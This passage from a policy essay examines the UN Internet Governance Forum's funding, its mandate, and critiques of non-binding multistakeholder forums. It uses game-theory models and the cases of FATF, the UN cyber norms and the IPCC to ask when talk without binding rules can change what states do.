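The UN's finances then made regular funding less attractive. On 1 July 2026 its controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that the regular budget would run out of cash by the end of August unless more money came in. He expected US arrears to reach about $1.8 billion by the end of the year if no new payments arrived, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). In October the Secretary-General proposed a 2027 budget of $3.3 billion, 1.2% below the 2026 level, and planned to abolish or downgrade more posts, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says*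 (2026). The IGF's 2025 spending was less than 0.1% of the proposed budget, but even a small new commitment is hard to defend when other offices are losing staff.

The old argument over funding was about control as well as money. UN DESA noted in 2010 that bringing the IGF into the UN's budget or formal structure would let governments request specific reports from it. Voluntary funding keeps that power from governments as a group but gives donors influence, since they can stop paying. Supporters of the IGF now disagree about funding. In the April 2026 discussion, a British official defended voluntary contributions as part of the forum's past success, while an Internet Society representative wanted more predictable funding. For now, a voluntary fund with 21 months of reserves looks safer than the UN budget that China wanted the IGF to join.

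### The same complaint without a deadline

Participants have asked for stronger outcomes at every stage of the IGF's history.

| Year | Who asked | Request |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Many governments and civil society groups | More tangible outcomes, especially in writing |
| 2012 | The working group on improvements | "More tangible outputs" |
| 2015 | Brazil and Turkey | More tangible outcomes |
| 2025 | The General Assembly | More substantive outcomes |
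| 2026 | A British official, among others | Clearer and more actionable outcomes |

The complaint persists partly because the people who make it want different things. Brazil wanted bolder recommendations, while the British official ruled out formal decisions or recommendations. If the IGF produced outcomes strong enough to satisfy Brazil, it could lose the support of governments and companies that accept it because it cannot bind them. The limits in the Tunis Agenda therefore help explain why participants keep complaining and why the forum has survived.

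Until 2025 the IGF's mandate would expire unless the General Assembly renewed it, so dissatisfied governments could bargain by withholding their support for renewal. The 2010 deadline led to a consultation with 124 contributions and then to the working group. The IGF now continues unless the Assembly decides otherwise, so critics no longer have an expiry date to bargain over. The forum must, however, report each year to the UN's science and technology commission, and the next WSIS review is due in 2035.

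Losing the deadline may matter less than it seems. Governments never used it to punish slow reform, and in 2015 they gave the forum a longer term despite the complaints. Permanence could also help organisers work on a subject for several years. Cassa and Esterhuysen suggest choosing one or two policy issues linked to specific decisions, working on them for two or three years, and then checking whether decision-makers used the results. This would test the IGF's influence better than any of the three reviews did. But nobody is required to do this, and Cassa and Esterhuysen also warn that permanence could entrench the forum's limitations.

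The programme for the first meeting since the decision, in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, shows little sign of the tighter focus that participants were already asking for in 2010. The IGF (2026) schedule lists 359 sessions, compared with just over 260 in 2025, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of session.

Some outside pressure remains, because donors can withdraw and governments will review the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. William Lee, an Australian official, told the April discussion that the IGF had to move quickly while it still had the opportunity, before that review.

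## The case against non-binding multistakeholder forums, and the replies

Most complaints at the IGF's mandate reviews were about its procedures and outcomes, but some critics doubt the value of any non-binding multistakeholder forum. They argue that a forum without powers has no effect, that equal participation hides differences in power, that discussion takes the place of regulation, or that the idea of multistakeholder governance is too vague to defend. These objections are not all consistent with each other, since an IGF that has no effect cannot also be holding back regulation.

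The debate reaches well beyond the internet. Scholte's *Multistakeholderism* (2020) describes the approach as a major alternative, and sometimes a challenge, to cooperation between governments on global risks. In *Norm dynamics in a post-hegemonic world*, Taggart and Abraham treat it as a norm that everyone who affects a global problem, or is affected by it, should help to address it. They add that the norm has spread to only part of the world.

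### No decision, no effect

The simplest objection is that states and companies change their conduct only when someone can bind them or penalize them for refusing. A forum that can't decide anything can do neither, so it can't change their conduct. Lu Heng, who runs a business dealing in internet addresses, wrote that "a microphone is not a lever" when he applied this argument to the newly permanent IGF in *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, published in CircleID.

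The Internet Governance Project offered better evidence in 2012, after six annual meetings. It asked why, if the IGF worked so well, powerful participants never used it for anything important. The US government had given the forum no role in reviewing ICANN under its 2009 agreement with ICANN, even though many participants credited that agreement partly to the IGF. Western governments had not considered it for a summit on cybersecurity. Engineers took technical questions to specialised bodies, and companies made most of their deals in private.

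The argument is weakest at its first premise. People also change what they do because they learn something or expect others to change. A body with power can adopt an idea from a body without any, as Brazil's telecoms regulator may have done with the community networks manual.

*Doing internet governance* (Epstein, Katzenbach and Musiani, 2016) takes this reply further. It defines governance as the ordering of social life, both through formal institutions and through the routine work of people who design, maintain and use the internet. On this view, a forum can take part in governing without deciding anything. But the definition may be too broad. If nearly every practice that affects behaviour counts as governance, then nearly every conference governs, and we still don't know how much difference the IGF makes.

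Lawyers reply more narrowly that non-binding texts can acquire legal weight. One World Trust notes that the European Court of Human Rights has attached importance to such texts. However, a court needs a text to cite, and the IGF does not adopt texts on behalf of its participants.

A weaker form of the objection remains after these replies. A forum without powers depends on someone with power wanting what it offers, and it is unclear who that would be for AI. In a speech published as the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024), Milton Mueller said that he laughs when he sees calls for global governance of AI, and asked, "What is their point of leverage for governance?" ICANN could make rules because everyone who wanted domain names to work worldwide had a reason to use the same root zone. AI developers share no such resource. But Mueller was talking about institutions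 meant to set rules, so his point is a good reason to doubt that the AI Dialogue will grow into a regulator but a weaker reason not to hold it.

### Equal seats and unequal power

Carr (2015), in *Power Plays in Global Internet Governance*, worries about almost the opposite, that multistakeholder arrangements do have effects and that these favour whoever was already powerful. Taking part takes money and staff time, so well-funded organisations do more of it and end up shaping the agenda and how everyone else discusses it. Because every group formally has a place, they all appear to have agreed to the result. Carr thinks the main beneficiaries are the US government and large US companies, whose interests she regards as broadly aligned.

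Carr's argument draws on Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who held that dominant groups rule partly by winning consent. She thinks civil society helps supply that consent. Its presence lets governments and companies show that they have consulted the public, but it has too little influence to obstruct them.

Some of her evidence comes from the preparations for NETmundial, a 2014 meeting on internet governance in São Paulo. A business association proposed five people to represent companies on a coordinating committee, all of them Americans working for US companies. More than two-thirds of the 60 organisations at a civil society planning meeting were from the West or from Brazil, the host country.

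Other critics focus on companies. Gleckman's *Multistakeholderism*, an article for the civil society alliance CIVICUS, starts from the premise that transnational corporations already control much of what billions of people need every day. He sees multistakeholder bodies as a new way for these corporations to try to govern. Michael Gurstein, a Canadian researcher, and the Just Net Coalition, a network of civil society groups he helped found, objected to giving companies an equal role in making public policy because they thought this role belonged to democratic institutions.

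Carr's evidence is mostly about ICANN, which sets binding policy for domain names, and NETmundial, which issued a joint statement. Companies could try to shape those outcomes. IGF workshops don't make decisions, but a company that dominates one may still influence which problems officials take seriously and which remedies they consider reasonable. Carr counts this influence as power too. To show that it occurs at the IGF, a researcher would need to know what officials thought before and after they attended.

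Supporters of the IGF usually reply that the alternative is often a meeting of governments alone. Drake (2016) recalls in *The Working Group on Internet Governance* that during the first phase of WSIS, non-governmental participants sometimes could not enter meeting rooms or had to leave them, and that the president of ICANN was among those shut out. In CircleID's *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents*, Alexander Klimburg, who works on international cybersecurity, adds that ignoring talks between governments is dangerous because governments can quickly undo what others have built. He points out that the International Committee of the Red Cross attends every discussion that could affect humanitarian law, including those it thinks should not be taking place.

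This reply is a comparison, so it could succeed even if Carr is right about everything. Whether it does depends on how well governments represent their people. Carr argues that governments have a claim to speak for their citizens that companies and campaign groups lack, and that limiting governments' role mostly weakens states that disagree with the US. A country without large technology companies or well-funded campaign groups may have only its diplomats to speak for it. But a campaigner whose government cuts off the internet during elections would be worse off if only that government could speak for her country.

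There are other options besides these two. Carr herself wants multistakeholder governance to include a wider range of companies and a more representative civil society, and does not call for an end to it. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, thinks that asking only whether a process is multistakeholder is too crude, because processes with little real participation have adopted the label. He proposes four largely independent criteria for meaningful inclusion, so a process can do well on one and badly on another.

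The IGF does not treat its participants entirely equally. In *Should WSIS End?*, published on CircleID in 2025, the Internet Governance Project complained that the forum treats "VIPs" separately and has a separate track for parliamentarians.

### Talk in place of rules

The claim that a forum displaces rules has three premises:

1. Some governments or campaigners want binding rules or a new authority.
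2. A forum gives them somewhere to make their case, so they press less hard elsewhere.
3. Without the forum, their pressure would have produced the rules or the authority.

Mueller's account of the IGF's origins supports the first premise and part of the second. As the Tunis summit ended, Mueller (2005) wrote that the compromise was a matter of finding acceptable wording and "did not resolve the real political impasse". He made a similar point in 2010, when he described the IGF as a safe outlet for critics. One World Trust quotes him as saying that the IGF was the kind of agreement that could get WSIS out of its deadlock. He did not say that governments would otherwise have agreed on a treaty.

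The second premise has some further support. Carr worries that including civil society placates people who want more attention to human interests. *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (Hofmann 2020) cites Powers and Jablonski, who observe that critics come under strong pressure to join a process because it needs wide participation to seem legitimate, and that this leaves less room for independent criticism of the results. The Internet Governance Project reported in 2012 that business interests and the US government had strongly resisted moves toward recommendations. It also accused an Australian domain-name operator of deliberately stifling discussion of the US government's contract with ICANN at a 2010 session.

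But dissatisfied governments kept pressing elsewhere. In 2011 several developing countries proposed a UN committee on internet policy that would have given states a larger role, and a year later 89 states signed the Dubai treaty. Security had been on the IGF's agenda since its first meeting, yet Russia still got negotiations started on a UN cybercrime treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The IGF may have relieved some of this pressure, but clearly not all of it.

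The third premise is doubtful for the naming system, the subject of Mueller's account. The US had refused intergovernmental oversight, and no treaty could have ended its control without its consent. There was also no agreed set of rules for the forum to displace. According to Hofmann's *Dismantling and Assembling a Governance Regime*, most of those involved opposed putting an intergovernmental body in charge of the internet but had no shared plan for an alternative. Without the IGF, the most likely result in 2005 was a longer deadlock.

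Displacing binding rules isn't always harmful. Mueller favours governance by non-state institutions, so he would have had little reason to regret losing a treaty that put governments in charge, but a campaigner who wanted legal limits on data collection would see a similar delay as a defeat.

This objection is the hardest to test, because a researcher would have to look for signs that demand for laws and treaties had weakened or gone elsewhere.

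| Where to look | Evidence of displacement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Official papers and lobbying letters | Officials or companies give the forum as a reason to wait | Drafters give forum discussions as a reason to act |
| Proposals for laws and treaties | Proposals fall after the forum takes up a subject, but not on similar subjects without a forum | Proposals follow the same trend on both, or rise |
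| Campaign groups' staff and budgets | Groups move people from lobbying legislators to attending the forum | Groups do both, or use the forum to recruit legislators |
| National laws | Countries active in the forum legislate later than similar countries that stay away | They legislate at the same time or earlier |

Official papers would be the most persuasive evidence because they can show why someone decided to wait. Comparisons between subjects are easier to misread because governments may create forums mainly for subjects on which they already know they can't agree. Few rules would then follow with or without a forum.

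Nobody appears to have made these comparisons for the IGF. The "containment box" remark is weak evidence of displacement, while the Brazilian disinformation bill is evidence against it. Researchers could gather better evidence on the AI Dialogue if they started now. They could list the AI bills and treaty proposals that were pending when it first met in July 2026, then record what happened to each and what reasons officials gave.

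### A fiction or a muddle

People often defend the IGF by pointing out that it is multistakeholder. This is a good defence only if the word specifies who takes part and how they share authority, and several scholars doubt that it does.

In his 2024 speech for the Internet Governance Project, Mueller said that the founders of ICANN and the regional registries for internet addresses never used the word "multistakeholder", though they often spoke of "privatization". The internet community adopted the word between 2002 and 2005, during WSIS, because it appealed to governments and campaign groups at the UN. He argues that it hid what was new about internet governance, that non-state institutions made policy and governments had no privileged position. Any organisation can now call itself multistakeholder by inviting enough people, and the label leaves open what he considers the real question: "who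 decides? And how do they decide?"

Hofmann (2016), in *Multi-Stakeholderism in Internet Governance*, calls multistakeholderism a fiction. She means that it makes a messy reality look coherent and that people then act on it and judge institutions by it, not that it describes something unreal. Hofmann later identified three promises in the story people tell about multistakeholder governance: those affected by global rules will have a voice, global policymaking will become more democratic, and its results will improve.

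Most of the case studies Hofmann reviewed reported disappointing results. One survey of partnerships for sustainable development, by Pattberg and Widerberg, found that most had not created new global norms, improved the implementation of existing rules or done much more to include marginalised groups. Hofmann thinks the multistakeholder idea remains popular, whatever its results, because it offers the hope of extending democracy beyond national borders. These findings apply only loosely to the IGF, because much of the research is about environmental partnerships, which usually have something specific to deliver.

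Her account of the IGF is more directly relevant. Participants work hard to maintain the categories that are supposed to represent them. Civil society and the technical community each asked for its own category, because the categories determine how many seats a group gets on committees and panels. Participants also disagree about what counts as an outcome, so they tend to judge the forum by its process.

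Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, tried to work out what the word covers. Their definition requires at least two of four types of participant: states, intergovernmental organisations, firms and civil society groups. There are six ways to choose two types, four ways to choose three and one way to include all four. The participants must also share authority, either evenly, with similar powers for everyone, or unevenly, with different powers for different groups. If one group commands and the others obey, the arrangement is a hierarchy and does not count. The number of possible forms is therefore:

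(6 + 4 + 1) × 2 = 22

Raymond and DeNardis then classified five institutions:

| Institution | Work | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Technical standards for the internet | Shared evenly |
| ICANN | Policy for domain names | Shared unevenly |
| International Organization of Securities Commissions | Cooperation on financial regulation | Shared unevenly |
| UN Global Compact | Voluntary principles for companies | Shared unevenly |
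| ITU | Telecommunications treaties and standards | Hierarchy, because only governments vote on treaties |

They concluded that much of internet governance may be closer to industry self-regulation than to multistakeholder governance. They also warned that companies can use multistakeholder arrangements to keep out newcomers, and that governments can use them to gain power in new areas.

The IGF isn't one of Raymond and DeNardis's five cases, and it is hard to classify because it makes no decisions over which participants could share authority. But they include the Global Compact, which is also non-binding, because it can help to set norms, and the IGF could qualify on the same generous basis. The "common understandings" planned for the AI Dialogue look more like the ITU's work, since others may contribute but governments have to agree.

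Klimburg replied to Mueller on CircleID that the lack of one agreed model is not a problem. He pointed out that China's leaders often appeal to democracy but have not managed to change what the word means. Raymond and DeNardis also keep the concept, because they think the variety shows that multistakeholder governance has several types.

These replies give good reasons to keep the word "multistakeholder", but if it can describe 22 different arrangements, the label alone gives no reason to expect a forum to be fair or effective. Mueller's question about who decides is more useful. At the IGF, nobody decides policy, and the Secretary-General appoints the group that plans the programme.

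### Weakness as an advantage

The positive case for the IGF is that it is useful because it can't decide anything. In a treaty negotiation, officials say little that their governments have not approved, because another delegation may write a concession into the next draft or quote a careless remark years later. The IGF has no text to negotiate, so officials can admit a problem, ask a basic question or try out an idea without committing their governments. Governments also risk little by joining, since losing an argument there creates no obligation.

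Some testimony supports this. The IISD's 2009 review, as One World Trust quotes it, credited the IGF with "overcoming traditional reluctance" to debate policy decisions openly internationally. The North American official who drew on IGF conversations when preparing policy recommendations is another example. But IGF sessions are public and mostly transcribed, which limits what an official can safely say in them. Much of the frank discussion probably takes place in the corridors, unrecorded.

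Governments can join a non-binding forum with little commitment, but they can also easily ignore it. One World Trust notes that many governments do not send representatives to meetings that take no decisions. It also cites David Souter, a regular participant, who thinks that people who disagree with the prevailing view of internet governance tend to stay away. If he is right, officials who speak freely at the forum may be speaking mainly to people who already agree with them.

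The Internet Governance Project argued in 2012 that "it is influence that attracts participation". One reader replied that the IGF needed people interested in the subject, "not a honey pot for lobbying". According to the Project's *WSIS+20 the UN Swallows the IGF* (2025), supporters of giving the forum a permanent place in the UN similarly hoped that governments would become more active and that big technology companies would then come for access to them. This could improve attendance, but it would also bring more of the lobbying that worried that reader.

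Writing a text can sometimes build trust, too. Nitin Desai, who chaired the Working Group on Internet Governance in 2004 and 2005, recalls in his preface to Drake's book that the group's members distrusted one another at first and had very different habits. Engineers looked for a rough consensus that ignored extreme views, while governments let a single dissenter block agreement. Desai banned personal attacks, and the same people kept meeting, but he thinks it mattered most that everyone took part on equal terms, including in the drafting. Drake adds that members had to explain their positions and persuade one another, because points without consensus would not go into the report. He thinks a group made up only of governments would probably have kept to its existing positions.

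NETmundial is a second counterexample. Its organisers combined comments from hundreds of people into a joint statement, and the Internet Governance Project reported that only the governments of Russia, Cuba and India explicitly distanced themselves from it.

Both groups had advantages that the IGF lacks. The working group was small, met over about seven months, and could list rival models where its members disagreed. NETmundial met soon after the Snowden disclosures and the US decision to give up its oversight role, when participants were unusually ready to cooperate. Mueller called NETmundial's tenth-anniversary event a disappointment. Thousands of people at an annual meeting would find it much harder to agree on a text, and trying could lose the IGF support. Russia rejected the NETmundial statement but accepted a permanent IGF.

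Governments are due to negotiate common understandings at the AI Dialogue's second session, so the Dialogue will give up part of the advantage of having no negotiated text. Officials who could speak fairly freely about severe AI risks in 2026 may have to be more careful in 2027, when their words could end up in a draft.

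## Which problems talk can solve without binding rules

A forum without powers may be able to change what states and companies do on some problems but not on others. Some agreements last without enforcement because nobody gains by breaking them, while others collapse because everyone gains by breaking them.

In a coordination problem, each party gains by doing what the others do, so an agreement is self-enforcing. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, used that term strictly, to mean that a party that breaks the agreement immediately harms itself, even if no one punishes it. For example, countries that agree on radio frequencies have little reason to ignore the agreement, because interference would spoil their own broadcasts too.

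In a restraint problem, everyone gains if all hold back, but each can gain more by not doing so. Coffee exporters faced this problem when they agreed to limit sales to keep prices up, since any of them could profit by selling more at the higher price. Stein argued that such agreements need ways to detect cheating and secure compliance. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected that scholars too often used this game as the model for all cooperation, when coordination problems behave differently and need different institutions.

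### When to believe a promise

Economists call talk cheap if it costs nothing, binds nobody and can't be verified. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that such talk can be useful but doesn't reliably lead people to the best outcome. The paper applies two tests to statements of a speaker's plans. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

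In one of their examples, Susan and Roberto want to have dinner together and can choose among several restaurants. Susan tells Roberto which one she is going to. If he believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too, and she has no reason to name a restaurant she does not plan to visit. Her statement passes both tests, so it is enough to get them to the same restaurant.

The three games below are illustrations with invented payoffs. In each, two parties choose at the same time, and higher numbers are better. In the exchange-point game, cooperating means joining the exchange point, while in the other two it means holding back.

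| Game | Both cooperate | Only one cooperates: its payoff | Only one cooperates: the other's payoff | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange point | 5 each | −3 | 0 | 0 each |
| Restraint | 3 each | 1 | 4 | 2 each |
| Assurance | 4 each | 1 | 3 | 2 each |

### Joining an exchange point

Two network operators are deciding whether to connect to a new internet exchange point. Each gains 5 if both join, but an operator that joins alone has paid for equipment with nobody to exchange traffic with, and loses 3. If an operator thinks that the other will join with probability p, its expected gain from joining is:

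5p − 3(1 − p) = 8p − 3

Staying out is worth 0, so an operator does better by joining when p is above 3/8, or 37.5%. An operator that puts the chance at 30% expects to lose 0.6 by joining, so it stays out. If a conversation at a workshop raises its estimate to 50%, it expects to gain 1 and joins, even though the equipment costs the same.

A promise to join passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests. An operator that expects the other to join wants to join too. An operator that plans to stay out gets a payoff of 0 whatever the other does, so it gains nothing by lying. Real competitors might lie, though, if they could profit from a rival's wasted investment.

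Money, like talk, can make participants more willing to join. If a donor pays for most of the equipment, so that joining alone costs 1, joining is worthwhile when the chance that others join is above 1/6. If joining alone costs 15, that chance must be above 3/4, and a friendly workshop is much less likely to be enough. This may be one reason discussion and donated equipment are so hard to separate in the history of African exchanges.

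### Racing and restraint

Now suppose two rivals are deciding whether to race ahead with a dangerous technology or hold back. If q is the chance that the other holds back, the expected payoffs are:

Race: 4q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 2q

Hold back: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Racing is better than holding back by 1 for every value of q. Even a party certain that its rival will hold back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. Talk alone therefore changes nothing in this game, because a promise to hold back fails both tests. The speaker would not want to keep the promise, and would want the listener to believe it whether or not the speaker planned to keep it.

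A penalty can change the outcome if it is large enough and likely enough. Since racing is always worth 1 more, holding back pays when:

chance of detection × penalty > 1

With a penalty of 4 and a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.8 and both parties still race. If inspectors raise the chance of detection to 30% and the penalty stays at 4, the expected penalty is 1.2 and both hold back.

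Repetition can also replace a formal penalty, since each party can threaten to stop cooperating if the other cheats. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each could retaliate. Suppose that each round of the restraint game leads to another with probability d, and that either party will race forever once the other has raced. Holding back then yields an expected total of 3/(1 − d), while racing immediately yields 4 + 2d/(1 − d), so holding back is better when d is above 1/2.

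Each party still needs monitoring to see what the other did. The parties must also face the choice to race repeatedly, and annual meetings don't ensure this if one round could settle the contest. Stein doubted that states often meet these conditions, because they worry about their survival and the stakes are usually high enough that they fear being exploited even once.

### Assurance

The last game differs from the restraint game in only two payoffs. Both parties now get 4 if they hold back together, and a lone racer gets 3. Each would like to hold back, but only if the other does:

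Hold back: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q

Race: 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q

A party does better by holding back when it thinks the probability q that the other will hold back is above 1/2. Two parties that trust each other can therefore hold back even with no penalty for racing, but without that trust they will race even though neither wants to.

A promise to hold back is self-committing here, because a party that expects the other to hold back prefers to do the same. But it is not self-signaling, because a party that plans to race would make the same promise, since it gets 3 if the other holds back and only 2 if the other races. Farrell and Rabin discuss a hunting game with this structure. They cite the game theorist Robert Aumann, who argued that such promises should carry no weight, but they suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

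Evidence is the safest way to settle the doubt. An inspector who can show each party that the other has stopped may raise q above 1/2, even without any power to punish. In a single round of the restraint game, the inspector would make no difference, because each party would race even if it knew the other had stopped.

It is often hard to know which game a real dispute resembles. A government might prefer mutual restraint but race because it thinks its rival wants to win. The rival could deny this, but a rival that did want to win would deny it too.

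### Where the simple games mislead

People cooperate more after talking than the restraint game predicts. In an experiment in *Cooperating with machines*, volunteers played three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, over several rounds. The rate of mutual cooperation between human players doubled when they could exchange messages. *Most People Keep Their Word Rather Than Their Money* cites several earlier experiments in which promises increased cooperation, in some cases by more than threats or punishment did. Farrell and Rabin suggest that many players feel better about cooperating when the other player does too, so for modest stakes they are really playing a coordination game.

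Enforcement still seems to help. In another experiment, groups that shared a pool of resources could talk and make their own rules. *Learning from regulatory failure* reports that 96% of the groups agreed on a way to conserve the pool, but only about a third chose to penalise members who broke the agreement. The median cooperation score was about 398 tokens for groups with penalties and 358 for the rest. The penalties probably don't explain the whole difference, because more cooperative groups may have been readier to adopt them.

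We should be careful about applying these results to governments, because an official may be risking a military or commercial advantage rather than a volunteer's few dollars. A volunteer may also feel guilty about breaking a promise, while an official can tell herself that she is protecting her country. Officials who meet every year might still develop some of the same loyalty to their promises, but we can't learn from the experiments how long it would last if they were strongly tempted to break them.

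Fearon raises a more basic objection, that few problems are purely about coordination or purely about restraint. There are usually several possible agreements that all states would prefer to none, so they must bargain over which to choose before they worry about cheating. For example, nearly everyone wanted the internet's naming system to have a single root zone, but governments fought for years over who should oversee it.

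Talk is less reliable when parties want different versions of an agreement. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that in one such game talk could produce partial coordination, but not complete coordination if the players' interests conflicted even slightly. Fearon adds that states have more reason to hold out for better terms if they expect an agreement to last, because they will live with the terms for longer. A long future can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even though it makes promises easier to enforce.

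### The Financial Action Task Force

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and it later set standards against terrorist financing too. Its standards are non-binding, and the problem they address requires restraint. Financial centres would all benefit if they all checked their customers, but a centre with lax checks can attract business from the others.

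At first FATF relied mainly on peer review and published its first black list only in 2000. Today, visiting experts assess a country's laws and practice about once a decade, and FATF's members discuss the report before deciding whether to list the country. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses, and the black list names those that have not cooperated.

Grey-listing does not itself restrict any transaction, but authorities with legal powers respond to it. When FATF changed its lists in October 2026, the US Treasury's financial crime unit told American banks to consider FATF's position when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). In Britain, HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) covers the same changes and the extra checks that firms apply to customers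 in high-risk countries. The European Commission has a mandate to identify high-risk countries itself, according to its *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*. A bank can face a penalty for ignoring its own country's rules, so national law gives the non-binding list some force.

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that banks moved resources away from listed countries and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. Evaluators of the IGF have struggled to document this kind of change in state policy.

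The size of the financial penalty is less certain. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated that grey-listing reduces banking and capital inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion, this would be $130 million to $260 million. They also compared flows just before and just after FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This comparison helps separate the effect of the listing from that of the weaknesses that led to it, since those weaknesses existed before publication.

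Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large fall in inflows. But several earlier studies that Lagarda and Verastegui review find little or no consistent effect, and results for the blacklist change with the sample and the definition of listing. The effect might be small because banks use many competing lists and can buy more detailed information about individual clients from screening companies.

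FATF may influence governments even if the losses are small, as long as finance ministers fear them. But passing laws may not reduce crime, and Lagarda and Verastegui state that their results do not show a reduction in money laundering. Inflows declined mainly in emerging and developing economies, and countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list.

FATF's influence came from peer review that identified weaknesses, a public list that drew attention to them, and banks and regulators that could act on the list. The countries behind FATF also controlled the financial centres that everyone else needed, an advantage few discussion forums have.

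### Voluntary norms for cyberspace

In 2015, government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under one norm, a state should not intentionally damage another's critical infrastructure in breach of its obligations under international law. The UN General Assembly called on all its members to follow the experts' report.

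That December, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. US prosecutors later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks, though Russia denied responsibility. Also in June 2017, a new group of UN experts failed to agree on another report.

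Governments reaffirmed the norms by consensus in 2021. Less than a year later, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an attack disabled part of a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia.

The norms may still have had some effect, since nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. They also gave governments an agreed standard to cite when they accused one another. But the payoffs resembled those of the restraint game, and the UN process didn't change the chance of detection or the penalty. Attackers can hide or deny their role, no common body decides who was responsible, and governments impose sanctions only when they choose to.

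The UN process had a clearer success with a coordination problem. In 2024 it launched a global directory of contact points, so that officials dealing with a cyberattack know whom to call in another country. Each government gains from being listed and gives up little.

Another 2015 agreement came with a more credible threat. The United States was considering sanctions when President Xi Jinping promised President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen. The threat of sanctions may have contributed, but that is uncertain because the decline had begun in 2014, before the promise. By 2018, US officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.

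### Climate science and climate negotiations

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, assesses research for governments but does not tell them what to do. Its reports go to treaty negotiators. The first assessment, in 1990, informed the climate convention that governments signed in 1992, and a 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming answered a request governments made when they adopted the Paris Agreement.

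A scientific panel can therefore influence what negotiators discuss and which targets they consider. It has more difficulty influencing emissions, because cuts are expensive and every country shares the benefit, whoever pays. The world emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2025 than in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement. Emissions might have grown faster without the panel, but better knowledge of the danger didn't remove each country's reason to let others pay for the cuts.

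Barrett calls enforcement the biggest difficulty with agreements to limit emissions in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start*. He gives two reasons. Some countries are tempted to benefit from others' cuts without making their own (the restraint game), while others might be willing to cut but want to know that their neighbours will do the same (the assurance game). Reporting and review can help the second group but cannot remove the temptation for the first.

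Governments also weakened the Paris Agreement so that more countries would join. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes how negotiators chose pledges and reviews with few legal duties so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since withdrawn twice. The paper presents the agreement as an example of a general dilemma, in which an institution can often have wide membership or demanding rules, but not both.

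Governments have had more success in protecting the ozone layer. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries that stayed out. According to *Earth stewardship*, the threat of these restrictions contributed to the treaty's success, and similar measures could turn a restraint problem into a coordination problem. A country loses little by staying out of a group with few members, but as more of its trading partners join, membership becomes the better choice. It also helped that chemical companies had developed substitutes, so governments were giving up much less than they would by abandoning fossil fuels.

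The UN's Scientific Panel on AI has a similar task to the IPCC's, but it reports to the AI Dialogue, while the IPCC reports to governments already negotiating under a treaty. Even if its science were as good, the AI panel would be less likely to influence decisions that require sacrifice, unless governments or regulators took up its findings elsewhere.

### Monitoring, a price and someone to decide

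Non-binding bodies are most likely to get parties to change conduct they would rather keep when someone checks what the parties do, someone penalizes those that break their commitments, and a body with power uses the results of the checks.

| Case | Who checks conduct | Price for defection | Who can act on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF | Peer reviewers | Listing, with possible loss of finance | Banks and national regulators |
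| UN cyber norms | Individual governments | Occasional sanctions | Individual governments |
| IPCC and the Paris Agreement | Countries report, experts review | Mostly criticism | Climate negotiators and national governments |
| IGF | Nobody | None | Any body that takes an interest |

A forum doesn't need all of these features itself. FATF can't fine a bank, and the IPCC doesn't negotiate, but others act on what they produce. Brazil's telecoms regulator could follow the IGF's manual without waiting for anyone else. But a government that has to give up an advantage will want to know which others are doing the same and what happens to those that don't.

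Monitoring and penalties also depend on each other. Governments can name the state behind a cyberattack, but this changes little if the attacker doesn't mind being named, and threatening sanctions does equally little if the attacker expects to stay hidden. Sending the results of talks to a decision-making body is not enough either, as the climate negotiations show, because its members may refuse to adopt a price they would have to pay themselves.

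Power may explain some of the difference between these cases. FATF's grey list has included Turkey and South Africa, but never the United States or China. In 2016 FATF's reviewers gave the United States the lowest possible rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but it was not listed. Listing can put pressure on a country that needs foreign banks, but it may not work against the country where those banks are based. When the most powerful parties also have the most to gain from breaking an agreement, monitoring may still reassure those that prefer restraint, but it will be much harder to penalize those that don't.

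## How the AI Dialogue compares with the IGF, and what its first session produced

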